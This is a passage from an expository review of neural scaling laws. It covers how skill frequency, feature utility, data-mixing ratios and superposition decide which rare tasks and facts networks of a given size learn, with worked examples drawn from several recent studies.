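Nam and colleagues checked their formulas against a network with one hidden layer that learned five switch problems. They fitted the formulas to training on a single problem, then used them to predict the rest. The problems emerged at about the predicted times, but the network took longer than predicted to finish learning each one. In a transformer trained with α = 0.9, the emergence times also grew as k^1.9, as predicted. They estimated that the network needed about 800 examples of a problem to learn it. At the frequencies they used, a training set would need about 1,350 examples in total to include that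 many of the most common problem, and about 17,700 to include that many of the rarest.

For width, the best fit assigned four hidden neurons to each problem, starting with the most common. The results varied a lot between runs because a network occasionally used its neurons on a rarer problem and left a more common one unlearned. Nam and colleagues suggest that some starting values favour rarer problems.

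Their formulas don't explain why networks usually learn common problems in preference to rare ones, though, because the formulas are based on the assumption that a model of size N learns the N most frequent skills. Michaud and colleagues likewise assume that a well-trained network learns the most useful skills first. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result for one kind of network in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*. Their network has to reproduce a sum of many parts, each depending on its own direction in the input. Neurons aren't assigned to parts in advance, so any neuron can end up learning any part.

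A neuron that starts at random has a small overlap with every direction. In the simplest version of the proof, the squared overlap u with a part of strength s grows at a rate of about 8su², which gives

u(t) = 1 / (1/u₀ − 8st)

where u₀ is the starting value. If u₀ is 0.001 and s is 1, the formula puts the jump at time 125. Halfway there, u is still only 0.002, and at 90% of the time it is 0.01. Nearly all of the visible learning therefore happens at the end, and a part with half the strength takes twice as long to get there.

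Once a neuron has fitted a part, that part no longer contributes to the error, so it stops attracting other neurons. The remaining neurons move on to weaker parts until every neuron has fitted one. A network with m neurons learns about m parts, up to a logarithmic factor, and further training doesn't add more. This mechanism would put a lasting limit on what small networks learn. Neurons usually fit the stronger parts first, but one that happens to start close to a weaker part can fit it earlier, which is consistent with the irregular runs that Nam and colleagues saw.

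If part k has strength k^(−0.8), the tenth part takes about 6 times as long to learn as the first and lowers the loss by a fortieth as much. The total loss then falls as a power law, with an exponent of 0.75 in training time and 0.6 in width. However, the assumed power law is in the strengths of the parts. Every example contains every part, and the inputs have no heavy tail. The proof therefore supports the general idea that networks learn the largest contributions first, but it doesn't show that they treat a rare task like a weak one.

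There is some evidence that learning one skill can affect learning another. When a training set had far fewer than 800 examples of a problem, Nam and colleagues' network learned less of it than their formulas predicted. They suspect that the network treats a handful of rare examples as noise in the more common problems. Their formulas leave out this effect because they treat each skill as independent of the others.

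### Do skills really come in equal, separate pieces?

Michaud and colleagues say that discreteness, the assumption that skills are all-or-nothing, is probably their riskiest assumption, and their measurements show why it is risky. If each prediction depended on a single all-or-nothing skill, the losses on individual tokens would fall into two clusters, one for tokens whose skill the model has and one for the rest. The Pythia models' losses don't form two clusters, and improvement on most tokens is spread over several model sizes. Michaud and colleagues reply that such tokens may need several skills, which models acquire at different sizes. This is possible, but it makes the assumption very hard to refute, because enough small steps can reproduce any smooth decline. Loss does drop suddenly on a few tokens, but this doesn't settle whether skills are discrete, because there was only one model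 of each size and some of the drops could be due to chance.

The spectral account derives a power law without discrete steps, so a smooth total loss curve can't show whether skills are learned in discrete steps. The claim that larger models learn rarer tasks doesn't depend on the answer, because a network could learn rare tasks gradually and still need to be large to learn them well.

The assumption that skills are independent is clearly too simple. It is hard to learn to compute x⁸ directly, but easy for a network that can already square numbers, because it only has to square three times. In Minniti and colleagues' model, the time needed to learn a skill is proportional to

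complexity given what the network already knows / share of examples that need the skill

If one skill comes up a tenth as often as another but is only a twentieth as complex, given what the network has already learned, it takes half as long to learn.

They tested this on switch problems in which a "child" problem uses the answer to its "parent". When the network saw the child only 1.1 times as often as the parent, it learned the parent first and could build on it. When it saw the child five times as often, it mostly learned the child first, apparently as a separate problem. In another experiment, each task combined a private component with one that all the tasks shared. The loss on one such task fell partway when the network learned the private component, plateaued, and fell the rest of the way when it learned the shared one. When a rare task depends partly on a common component, the task's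 own frequency therefore understates how much relevant training the network gets.

The number of levels in the data can matter as much as frequency. For one artificial family of layered data, *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) estimates that error drops at about v × m^L training examples, where v is the number of symbols, m is the number of ways to write each symbol out at the next level down, and L is the number of levels. Each additional level multiplies the number of examples needed by m.

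The power law can hold even when skills depend on one another. Minniti and colleagues suppose that a few general skills, such as recognising a noun phrase, support a growing number of specialised ones. If each level has ten times as many skills as the one above it, and each skill comes up a twelfth as often as those in the level above, frequency falls with rank at an exponent of about 1.08. In their switch problems, the fitted size exponents were within 6% of the predicted ones, and the data exponents within 27%. As in the earlier test, they set the frequencies themselves, and they haven't tried the method on natural language.

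Equal cost is the assumption that matters most for model size. If skill k takes up a number of parameters proportional to k^δ, the size exponent becomes

α / (1 + δ)

The size exponent alone therefore doesn't determine the frequency distribution. An exponent of 0.083 fits skill frequencies that fall as k^(−1.083) if every skill takes the same number of parameters, or as k^(−1.166) if the number of parameters per skill grows in proportion to its rank k.

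The simple version appears to conflict with measured exponents. If every skill needs the same number of parameters, the data exponent has to be smaller than the size exponent. In Besiroglu and colleagues' refit it is slightly larger, and Maloney and colleagues note that it was also larger in Kaplan and colleagues' measurements. This could happen if rarer skills need more parameters, but the number would have to rise steeply. If every skill needs the same number of examples, the refit's data exponent of 0.366 implies that α is about 0.58. The size exponent of 0.348 then requires δ to be about 0.66, so the thousandth skill would need about 95 times as many parameters as the first. The implied frequency slope is −1.58, which is far from the −1.24 that Michaud and colleagues measured, although their method is too rough to rule out −1.58.

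### Exponents from the statistics of text

Predicting exponents from text alone, without fitting them to loss curves, would be a stronger test. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory that does this for scaling with the amount of data, based on how far back in a text a model can find useful information.

Nearby words are strongly correlated, and the correlation weakens with distance. Suppose it falls as n^(−c) for tokens n places apart. In a training set of D tokens, random noise in the measured correlations is about 1/√D. A model can only learn to use a correlation larger than this noise, so the furthest useful distance grows as D^(1/(2c)). If c were 1, a hundred times as much data would let the model use text ten times further back.

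Longer context makes the next token easier to predict. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that the remaining uncertainty approaches its minimum as n^(−γ), where n is the length of the context. Putting the two together, excess loss should fall as

D^(−γ/(2c))

They estimated γ from how the losses of well-trained models fell as context length increased, and got 0.325 for a collection of simple stories and 0.265 for Wikipedia articles. The predicted exponents closely matched the loss curves of two types of transformer they trained from scratch.

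In this theory, more data helps because it reveals weaker, longer-range relations. The theory doesn't use skill frequencies, so its success doesn't support the quantization model, even though both start from power laws in text.

Cagnetta and colleagues also didn't test the effect of model size. They deliberately used models large enough that only the amount of data limited performance, so their formula has no term for size and doesn't predict what a smaller model would fail to learn from the same text. The quantization model's α/(α+1) could be used to convert a data exponent into a size exponent, but only by relying on that model's assumptions about skill frequencies and equal resources per skill, which are in question.

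## How tasks compete for a limited number of features

The quantization model assumes, without deriving it, that a small network fills up with the most common skills. Huang and colleagues prove a similar rule for a very simple network that learns several tasks at once. In their rule, what the network learns depends on more than how common each task is, so it can use its limited room for a common task's minor features and miss a rare task's most important one.

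### A network that can keep only N features

The input is a list of random numbers (1,024 in the experiments), each drawn independently with mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is a direction in the input space, and its value is a weighted sum of the input numbers. Every task has its own features. The correct output for task k is a list of its features' values, with the value of feature j multiplied by √λ_kj, where λ_kj is the feature's strength. All the features are at right angles to each other, so knowing one feature's value reveals nothing about the others.

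The network has an encoder that all tasks share and a separate decoder for each task. The encoder reduces the input to N numbers, where N is the width, and each decoder turns those numbers into an answer for its task. Every example is labeled with its task, so the network can't mix the tasks up, and they compete only for room in the encoder.

The theorem is that the encoder with the lowest loss keeps the N features with the highest utility, where utility is task frequency times feature strength:

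u_kj = π_k × λ_kj

The proof is short when the features are all at right angles.

1. Take one feature of strength λ, and let c be the share of it that the encoder keeps. If the feature's direction lies entirely within the encoder's N directions, c is 1. If it is at right angles to all of them, c is 0. The best decoder recovers the kept part exactly and can only guess the rest, so the average squared error on this feature is λ(1 − c).
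2. The task makes up a fraction π of the examples, so the feature adds πλ(1 − c), or u(1 − c), to the total loss. Summed over all features of all tasks, the loss is the sum of every u minus the sum of every u × c. The first sum doesn't depend on the network, so the best encoder is the one with the largest second sum.
3. No c can be more than 1, and all the c's together can't exceed N, because N directions have room for only N features at right angles.
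4. Suppose the encoder keeps part of one feature but not all of another with higher utility. Shifting a little of c from the first to the second lowers the loss. The loss therefore can't be at its minimum until c is 1 for the N features with the highest utility and 0 for all the others.

The remaining loss on a task equals the total strength of its missing features. More data or a better optimiser can't reduce it, because the proof assumes perfect training.

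### Three tasks as an example

Suppose tasks A, B and C make up 70%, 25% and 5% of the examples, and the features of each task have strengths 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The features with the highest utility are:

| Rank | Feature | Frequency × strength | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A's first | 0.70 × 1 | 0.700 |
| 2 | B's first | 0.25 × 1 | 0.250 |
| 3 | A's second | 0.70 × 1/4 | 0.175 |
| 4 | A's third | 0.70 × 1/9 | 0.078 |
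| 5 | B's second | 0.25 × 1/4 | 0.063 |
| 6 | C's first | 0.05 × 1 | 0.050 |
| 7 | A's fourth | 0.70 × 1/16 | 0.044 |

A network of width 5 learns nothing about C, while a network of width 6 learns C's first feature. A's third feature is a ninth as strong as C's first, but networks learn it at a smaller width because A is 14 times as common as C.

Changing the mixture of examples can reduce the width needed to learn C. If C rises to 10% of the examples and A falls to 65%, C's first feature has a utility of 0.10 and ranks fourth, so a network of width 4 is enough to learn it.

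If C stays at 5% but has ten features of strength 0.1 instead of one strong feature and a tail of weaker ones, each feature has a utility of 0.005. Eleven of A's features and seven of B's rank higher, so a network of width 18 still does no better on C than guessing. The next ten directions all go to C, so the network abruptly learns the whole task as its width grows by about half, from 18 to 28. Complexity therefore matters as well as frequency, because spreading a task's signal over many features lowers the utility of each one. Raising C's share to 17% at A's expense would also have let the network learn all of C, even at width 18.

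The example also shows roughly how much more width a rarer task requires. When strengths fall as 1/j², the number of features with a utility above u grows as 1/√u. If C were four times rarer, 37 features instead of 18 would rank ahead of its ten, so a network would need to be about twice as wide to start learning C.

Real tasks often share features, and Huang and colleagues' general proof covers that case. A shared feature's utility is the sum of its utilities for each task that uses it. If C's first feature in the original example were also A's fourth, it would have a utility of 0.094 and rank fourth, just as if C had become twice as common. How much this helps rare tasks depends on which features they share. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) assumes that different kinds of text share basic skills, while their rare, specialised skills are mostly separate. If so, a rare task's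 specialised features get little help from other tasks.

Like the two-task simulation, this example has no heavy tail, so it supports the claim about rare tasks but does not explain why loss falls smoothly as networks get larger.

### Do trained networks follow the ranking?

The theorem describes the best possible encoder, which training might not find. Huang and colleagues therefore trained networks of different widths on 32 tasks, using a version of Adam. In the cleanest test, each task had one feature and all features were equally strong, so utility depended only on frequency. The theorem then predicts that a network of width N learns only the N most common tasks. Across 17 widths from 1 to 64, networks first learned each task at the predicted width or at the next width tested.

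In the other runs, each task had many features, with the jth feature's strength proportional to 1/j², and five features carried 90% of a task's signal. Huang and colleagues varied how unequal the task frequencies were. In the most even mixture, the rarest task made up about 1.8% of the examples, and the theorem predicts that its first feature is learned at a width of about 33. In the most uneven mixture, the rarest task made up about 0.06%, and the theorem predicts that none of its features are learned below a width of 114, because dozens of the common tasks' minor features have higher utility than its first feature. The five widths tested, from 8 to 128, are too far apart to confirm these exact thresholds, but the boundary between learned and unlearned tasks followed the prediction in all four mixtures.

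The researchers also varied complexity by making feature strengths fall off quickly in the most common task and slowly in the rarest. In the widest range of complexity, the simplest task needed 2 features for 90% of its signal and the most complex needed 12. Frequency alone no longer predicted the order of learning. The network learned the third feature of the rarest task before some minor features of more common tasks. Utility still predicted the losses well.

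These runs test the utility rule well, but they are a confusing test of the idea that complex tasks need larger networks. Here, a more complex task had stronger later features, and so more signal in total. The third feature has strength 1/3 if strength falls as 1/j, but only 1/27 if it falls as 1/j³, so for that feature the slower decline makes up for a ninefold difference in frequency. In the worked example, C's signal was spread thinly across its features, so each one was weaker. "Complex" can therefore mean that a task has more to learn or that each piece of it is worth less, and these have opposite effects on when the network learns a given feature.

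In the million-step runs, at six widths from 8 to 256, the loss on tasks that didn't fit stayed close to that of a network that always predicts the average answer, with no sign of a late decline. The loss on tasks that did fit was already near zero after 100,000 steps. It is fair to say that the narrow networks in these runs never learn the rare task.

A network of width 8 can represent most of any single task, but it can't represent all 32 together, and the tasks' frequencies determine which ones it misses. Language models may be less constrained because they are nonlinear and can let features overlap, so their width doesn't strictly limit how many features they can hold.

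### Biographies mixed into web text

A similar competition appears in language models. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) invented hundreds of thousands of people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study and employer. They wrote these facts out in varied sentences, mixed the biographies into ordinary web text, and trained models with the Pythia architecture on the mixture, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. To test a model, they gave it the beginning of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and checked whether it completed the fact exactly, which guessing would do about 0.4% of the time.

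The mixing ratio r is the share of training tokens that come from the biographies. With r fixed and biographies of 320,000 people, small models recalled almost nothing, but above a certain model size recall jumped to more than 60%. This jump required a larger model when r was smaller.

Changing the ratio r at a fixed model size had a similar effect. A model with 70 million parameters, trained on 32 billion tokens, recalled 0.4% of the facts at r = 0.2, 7% at 0.3, 40% at 0.4 and 58% at 0.45. Recall rose more suddenly in a model with 410 million parameters and 1.28 million people to learn about, from near zero at 0.3 to 80% at 0.4. The 2.8-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models also had thresholds, although those runs were much shorter and covered only 10,000 or 20,000 people.

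A lower ratio also means fewer chances to learn each fact. One set of runs controls for this, although Gu and colleagues present those runs only as a check on their training settings. They trained the 70-million-parameter model at three ratios and adjusted the length of training so that it saw each biography equally often. They also ran the lowest ratio for much longer.

| Share of tokens from biographies | Training tokens | Times each biography appeared | Facts recalled |
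|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 billion | about 400 | 87% |
| 40% | 32 billion | about 400 | 40% |
| 20% | 64 billion | about 400 | 0.5% |
| 20% | 512 billion | about 3,000 | near zero |

If the small model were just learning slowly, the first three rows should have been about the same. The first row also rules out the simplest kind of capacity limit, since a model of this size can evidently store most of the facts, though it fails to when there is enough other text to learn.

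Doubling the batch size puts twice as many biographies into each update without changing their share of the tokens. Gu and colleagues varied the batch size by a factor of four and found the same pattern each time, so the pattern depends on the biographies' share of the tokens rather than their number per update.

Thresholds also appeared for tasks that require learning a rule. Gu and colleagues took a collection of mathematical web pages and replaced the documents that mentioned "slope" with worked examples of finding the slope of a line through two points. They mixed this collection into web text and again found that models failed below a certain size or mixing ratio. The successful models had not just memorised the answers. In one typical run, the model was trained on fewer than 3.5 million of the 99 million possible questions, yet it answered 60% of randomly chosen questions correctly.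 In a second task, finding the largest of 30 numbers, the 70-million-parameter model reached 60% accuracy after training on fewer than 3,500 different examples out of about 10⁶⁰ possible lists.

### Packing a knapsack

Gu and colleagues explain the thresholds with the fractional knapsack problem, in which a thief fills a bag with goods that can be divided, such as gold dust and flour. The thief does best by taking as much as possible of whatever is worth most per kilogram, then moving on to the next most valuable. In a language model, weight corresponds to capacity, measured in bits of stored information, and value corresponds to the reduction in average loss. The theorem about the encoder is a special case in which every feature takes up one unit of capacity.

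Suppose each fact comes up in a fraction p of the predictions in the biographies. Storing one more bit of a fact lowers the loss on those predictions by one bit, and so lowers the average loss over the whole mixture by r × p bits. Each additional bit lowers the loss by the same amount until the model has stored all the facts.

Web text is different because the most useful patterns come first and later ones are worth less. If the loss on web text is a constant plus A/M^α for a model with capacity M, one more bit of capacity lowers it by αA/M^(α+1). Multiplying by the share of web text gives its marginal value, the reduction in average loss from one more bit spent there. A small model gains more by spending everything on web text. The two marginal values are equal when

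(1 − r) × αA/M^(α+1) = r × p

Below this capacity, the best possible model stores no facts. Above it, all additional capacity goes to facts until every fact is stored, and after that to web text. Recall therefore rises from zero to complete over a range of sizes just wide enough to hold the facts. That range can be narrow. Each invented biography contains about 46 bits, so 320,000 of them contain about 15 million bits. At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured in earlier experiments, storing them takes about 7 million parameters. The ten equal features in the worked example produced a jump for the same reason.

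Solving for frequency gives a prediction to test. When r is small, the overall frequency that a fact needs, r × p, is proportional to

1/M^(α+1)

The quantization model implies the same relation between size and the rarest skill a network learns. To test it, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 people into 100 groups of very unequal frequency and looked for the point at which each model's recall fell below 80%. They got α = 0.283 from the loss on web text, which predicts an exponent of 1.283, and measured an exponent of 1.152. With the predicted exponent, a model ten times larger learns facts roughly 19 times rarer, compared with 14 times for the measured exponent. This is a reasonable match, given that the prediction comes entirely from the web text and not from the biographies. But the theory assumes the power law for web text, so it can't explain where scaling laws come from.

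Outside controlled mixtures, the relation is much looser. Gu and colleagues used the number of views of a Wikipedia page as a stand-in for how often a fact appears in training data, and estimated how popular a fact had to be before published models could recall it reliably. This threshold was generally lower for larger models, but the slope differed between model families. They used the overall trend to estimate the size of GPT-4 from the facts it could recall, and got 514 billion parameters, with a 95% interval from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion. They also expect thresholds to blur in real datasets, where facts differ in frequency and difficulty and each has its own threshold.

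The theorem covers only random facts, so it doesn't apply to the slope task, but the same argument holds informally. A rule takes up some capacity no matter how many examples of it there are, so it is worth learning only if it comes up often enough.

Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, looked for this kind of allocation in a mixture of mathematics and general knowledge. The loss on mathematics fell 2.4 times as much from the small model to the large one as from the small model to the medium one. For knowledge the ratio was 4.3, so a larger share of its improvement came between the medium and large models. They conclude that the division of capacity changes as models grow. This doesn't follow if both losses are power laws with the same exponent, because the best division is then the same at every size, and they later assume roughly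 this. The exponents may differ, or part of the knowledge may behave like Gu and colleagues' facts and get almost no capacity until the model is large enough.

### Never, or not in practice?

Gu and colleagues also measured how long the 70-million-parameter model needs to reach a given level of recall. If it only needs enough exposures to each fact, halving the ratio should double the training time, and it roughly did for ratios above 0.4. Below that, the time grew much faster. The model reached 40% recall after about 32 billion tokens at a ratio of 0.4, but at 0.2 its recall was still no better than guessing after 512 billion, 16 times as many.

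They fitted curves to the training times at ratios of 0.3 and above, then extrapolated them to lower ratios. At 0.25, the model needed more than 2.9 times as long as a power law predicted and more than twice as long as an exponential in 1/r predicted. They describe the growth in training time as "exponential or even superexponential" and conclude that learning at low ratios is "impossible or practically infeasible".

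Impossible and infeasible are different claims, and they favour different explanations. An exponential gives a finite training time for every ratio, however small, so a model that follows one is only very slow. With a true threshold r*, the time would grow without limit as the ratio came down towards it, for example as

T = constant / (r − r*)

As r falls toward r*, this rises faster than any exponential in 1/r, so a true threshold would produce faster-than-exponential growth. But some curves without a threshold are just as steep, and we can't distinguish the two cases with a few measurements from one small model.

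The knapsack theory implies that a model below the threshold would never learn the facts, since the best possible model there stores none of them. However, the theory describes the result of perfect training, not the course of actual training. The apparent threshold also moved when Gu and colleagues trained for longer. At a ratio of 0.3, the model recalled only 7% of the facts after 32 billion tokens, but it eventually passed 40%. Part of the apparent threshold in the shorter runs was therefore slow learning.

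The evidence suggests that small language models don't learn the rare facts in practice, but it doesn't establish that they never would. It is also unclear what stops them. They may have no capacity to spare for the facts, or they may store them briefly and lose them while training on web text. Either would make the facts' share of the training tokens matter more than the number of exposures. Switching a model that had learned the facts at a ratio of 0.8 to a ratio of 0.2, as in the retraining test suggested earlier, would show whether it could keep them.

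### Raising the frequency instead of the size

If utility decides what a network learns, a developer can make a rare task more common in the training data instead of making the model larger. Huang and colleagues suggest this might be more efficient. But simply adding more of the task leaves fewer tokens for everything else. Gu and colleagues raised the task's share of the training data to 30% for a 410-million-parameter model learning about 1.28 million people. The model still recalled nothing about them, and its average score on five standard language tests fell by 2.1 points.

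They tried two remedies that raise the frequency of each fact while keeping the biographies' share of the tokens fixed. The first is to throw some of the people away. At a ratio of 0.2, with the model size and the total number of tokens unchanged, they got these results:

| People kept | Share of the original 1.28 million | Facts recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 1,280,000 | 100% | 0.4% |
| 800,000 | 62.5% | 1.2% |
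| 720,000 | 56.25% | 39.8% |
| 640,000 | 50% | 37.5% |
| 320,000 | 25% | 23.5% |

The scores appear to count everyone in the original set, so the 23.5% in the last row would mean that the model learned nearly all of the 25% it saw. Gu and colleagues raised recall from the level of guessing to about 40% by discarding 44% of the people, but discarding 37.5% had almost no effect. Such a sudden change is hard to explain without some kind of threshold. If the limit at a ratio of 0.2 is between 720,000 and 800,000 people, the theory predicts that the full set of 1.28 million should need a ratio of about 0.3. The measured threshold was between 0.3 and 0.4.

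The losses on web text fit less well with the idea that facts and web text compete for capacity. If they do compete, a model that stores the facts should predict web text slightly worse. Compared with a model trained on web text alone, loss was 0.02 higher in the three runs that learned the facts and only 0.001 higher in the run with all 1.28 million people. But it was also 0.02 higher in the run with 800,000 people, which learned almost none of the facts.

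The second remedy is to write the facts more compactly. Gu and colleagues continued training an existing 410-million-parameter model on real Wikipedia biographies of about 275,000 people, at a ratio of 0.1. They added short entries containing only a name, a birth date and an occupation, and made fewer passes over the data to keep the number of tokens the same. When the short entries totaled 10% of the length of the original biographies, each fact appeared about twice as often and the model learned four times as many birth dates. At 30%, each fact appeared about three times as often and the model learned 20 times as many. Adding the short entries barely changed the loss on other text. On the same biographies, discarding half of the people quadrupled the number of facts learned.

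A twentyfold gain from a threefold rise in frequency is expected near a threshold. But the short entries also put the name right next to the date, which may make the connection easier to learn. Discarding people is a better test of the mechanism because it doesn't change the wording, but compact rephrasing is a more useful remedy because it keeps everyone in the data.

Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) start from a different point but give similar advice in *Cram Less to Fit More*. They show that when the training data contain more facts than a model can hold, it recalls fewer than its capacity would allow, and that this gets worse when some facts appear much more often than others. They propose removing some facts and evening out the frequencies of the rest, using only the training loss to decide what to keep.

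Making a task more frequent can substitute for making the network larger only up to a point, because a network of fixed size loses one feature when it gains another. In the three-task example, doubling C's share at width 4 makes the network gain C's first feature but lose A's third. A network of width 6 has both. The best mixture therefore depends on the size of the model. Gu and colleagues point out that developers who test a small specialised dataset on a small model may see no benefit and wrongly conclude that it would not help a large one.

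## Overlapping features, and scaling without heavy-tailed data

In the network that Huang and colleagues analysed, stored features are at right angles to each other, so a network of width N can store only N of them. A network with a nonlinear step can store many more if their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. A small network might then store a rare feature poorly instead of missing it. Superposition can also make loss fall as a power law in width when the data have no heavy tail, so it is a rival explanation of scaling laws.

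### Two features in one number

Suppose a network has only one number to record both whether a text is in French and whether it is a recipe. It can use positive values for French and negative values for recipes. To read off "French", it applies a ReLU, a common nonlinear operation in neural networks that replaces negative values with zero. To read off "recipe", it flips the sign and then applies the ReLU. This only goes wrong for French recipes, because the two signals partly cancel.

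*Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) compares the error a network removes by adding a feature in this way with the error that collisions add. Suppose the new feature occurs with frequency p and the existing one with frequency q, independently, and that the strength of each, when present, is spread evenly between 0 and 2. The average squared strength is then 4/3. Storing the new feature removes an error of about 4/3 × p, while collisions add an error of 4/3 × p × q. If q is 1%, storing the feature removes about 100 times as much error as it adds.

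The new feature's frequency p appears on both sides and almost cancels out, so a feature that occurs once in a million texts is about as worthwhile to add, relative to the harm it does, as one that occurs once in a hundred. When features are at right angles, by contrast, a rare feature has to displace a more useful one.

The nonlinear step is essential. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that any linear method of reading two features from one number leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. With a ReLU, the unexplained fraction shrinks towards zero as the features become rarer.

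### Dropping features or letting them overlap

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used a larger version of this set-up to study how loss depends on width. Each example is a list of n features, most of them zero. Feature i is present with probability p_i, and on average one feature is present per example. The network compresses the list into m numbers, where m is the width, and is trained to reconstruct the list from them. Each feature has a vector of m numbers, which the network uses both to write the feature in and to read it out. The network then adds an adjustable constant to each value it reads out and applies a ReLU. The loss is the squared error of the reconstruction.

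They controlled overlap with weight decay, a training setting that normally shrinks parameters a little at each step. With positive weight decay, vectors that don't lower the loss enough shrink to almost nothing, and the network drops those features. Negative weight decay pushes every vector's length towards 1, so the network keeps nearly all the features, and they must overlap. This let them compare networks of the same width, trained on the same data, that differed mainly in overlap.

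When there is little overlap, which they call weak superposition, the network stores roughly the m most common features and ignores the rest. Its loss is

4/3 × (summed frequency of the missing features)

The quantization model is based on this sum, which gives a power law in width only if the frequencies also follow a power law. If frequency falls with rank i as i^(−a), with a above 1, loss falls with width m as m^(−(a−1)). For a = 1.2, halving the loss requires a network 32 times as wide.

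Under strong superposition, where the network keeps nearly all the features, the scaling hardly depended on the feature frequencies. Liu and colleagues trained networks with widths from 8 to 1,024 on 10,240 features, using three frequency distributions. Loss fell as a power of width, with an exponent of 1.0 when the frequencies followed a power law, 1.01 when they fell exponentially with rank, and 0.89 when they fell linearly. Doubling the width therefore roughly halved the loss. At a given width, networks with more overlap had lower losses.

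### Why the loss falls as 1/m

The 1/m arises because two vectors of length 1, pointing in random directions in m dimensions, have a mean squared overlap of 1/m. Their overlap is their dot product, which is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if they coincide. If we choose the axes so that the first vector lies along the first axis, the overlap is the second vector's first coordinate. The squares of the second vector's m coordinates add up to 1, and all directions are equally likely, so each square has the same average, 1/m.

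When a feature of strength v is present, the readout for another feature is off by v times their overlap. This adds a squared error of v² times the squared overlap, and the squared overlap is on average proportional to 1/m. The adjustable constants and the ReLU remove some of this error, but Liu and colleagues argue that they don't change how it scales. The features' frequencies determine how much each pair counts in the average error, but if every pair's error shrinks as 1/m, the average does too, whatever the frequencies.

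Training can only do slightly better than random directions. For n vectors of length 1, the mean squared overlap is at least

(n − m) / (m(n − 1))

With m = 100 and n = 10,000, this is 0.0099, compared with 0.01 for random vectors. A typical overlap is about 0.1, or an angle of 84 degrees.

The table compares the two regimes for 10,000 features. The columns for missing features assume that the network stores only the m most common ones.

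| Width m | Occurrences missed, frequency ∝ 1/rank | Occurrences missed, equal frequencies | Lowest mean squared overlap if all are stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 47% | 99% | 0.0099 |
| 200 | 40% | 98% | 0.0049 |
| 400 | 33% | 96% | 0.0024 |

Doubling the width from 100 to 200 halves the overlap error whatever the feature frequencies are. It lowers the loss from missing features by 15% if the frequencies follow Zipf's law, but by only 1% if they are all equal.

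The argument works less well for very large numbers of features, because only about m²/2 vectors can all have equally small overlaps with each other. In the trained networks, about this many features had vectors longer than 1, which Liu and colleagues call strongly represented. With m = 100 and n = 10,000, this is about 5,000, or half the features. The vectors for the other half overlap more, mostly with each other. Under Zipf's law, the less common half of the features accounts for only about 7% of occurrences, so the total loss can stay low even when thousands of rare features are poorly stored.

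The 1/m rule also fails when frequencies fall steeply enough. If the exponent a is above about 1.5, loss falls roughly as m^(−2(a−1)), which matches the summed frequency of the features beyond rank m²/2. If the loss were the sum of this term and a 1/m term, the slower 1/m term would dominate in wide networks, but the measured loss follows the faster one. Liu and colleagues suggest that training tends to produce the faster decline, but acknowledge that their rule is an observation and that they haven't solved the model.

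### What overlap does to rare features

Even under strong superposition, more common features are stored more accurately. Liu and colleagues found that these features were more likely to have vectors longer than 1. In a similar model with mildly unequal frequencies, Guo and colleagues found that the more common features had slightly shorter vectors but still overlapped less with others. Overlap is therefore a better measure than length of how well a feature is stored.

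Rare features suffer even if every feature has the same amount of overlap. When k other features are present, Guo and colleagues approximate the noise in a feature's readout as normally distributed, with variance

k × 4/3 × (mean squared overlap)

Suppose k is 10 and the network counts a feature as present whenever its readout is above 1, the average strength of a feature that is really there. A feature that occurs in one of every 10,000 examples is absent from the other 9,999, and each of those is a chance for a false alarm. With 10,000 features in total:

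| Width | Standard deviation of the noise | False alarms per true occurrence, feature in 1 of 100 examples | Feature in 1 of 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.3 | about 30 |
| 200 | 0.26 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| 400 | 0.18 | almost none | almost none |

At width 100, the readout is useful for the common feature but nearly useless for the rare one. At width 400, it works for both. The noise falls gradually with width, but two doublings are enough to make the rare feature reliable. A real network would learn its decision threshold, and the normal approximation overstates large errors, so the exact numbers matter little. But the example still shows how a larger network could become much better at a rare task even if the smaller one had already stored the relevant feature.

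A small network may also drop rare features entirely, even without weight decay. Guo and colleagues varied E, the average number of features present per example.

 Dropping a feature costs an error that doesn't depend on width. Storing it adds overlap noise, which grows with E and shrinks with m. The two balance at a critical width of roughly

E × log(n/E)

With 10,000 features and E = 50, this is about 265, up to a constant factor. Below the critical width, the network stored some features and dropped others even when all were equally common, though it always stored more than m. Above it, the network stored every feature, and the loss fell roughly as 1/m. When frequencies were unequal, the rarest features were the last to be stored. Liu and colleagues gave their networks an easier task, with between 1 and about 7.5 features present per example.

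Storing a feature is also easier than computing with it. Shi and colleagues describe a proof by Adler and Shavit about families of simple logical tasks, such as reporting whether two given features are both present. If a network design of fixed depth and precision can handle every task in such a family, the number of outputs it can compute grows no faster than about m²/log m, whereas the number of sparse features a layer can store grows exponentially with m. A small network might therefore have the capacity to represent the digits of a rare sum but not to add them.

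### Do language models behave this way?

Language models have more tokens than dimensions. A typical vocabulary has at least 50,000 tokens, while most models have a width of at most a few thousand. Liu and colleagues examined the output layers of four families of published models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The output layer has one vector per token, which it uses to score how likely that token is to come next. Every token had a vector of substantial length, and the mean squared overlap between vectors fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the width.

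The overlaps alone are weak evidence, since random vectors would show the same pattern. The losses are a better test. Liu and colleagues measured them on four collections of text and fitted a single width exponent to all the models, with a separate constant for each combination of model family and text collection. The exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04, a little over two standard errors below the predicted value of 1. For the Chinchilla models, they converted Besiroglu and colleagues' size exponent into a width exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

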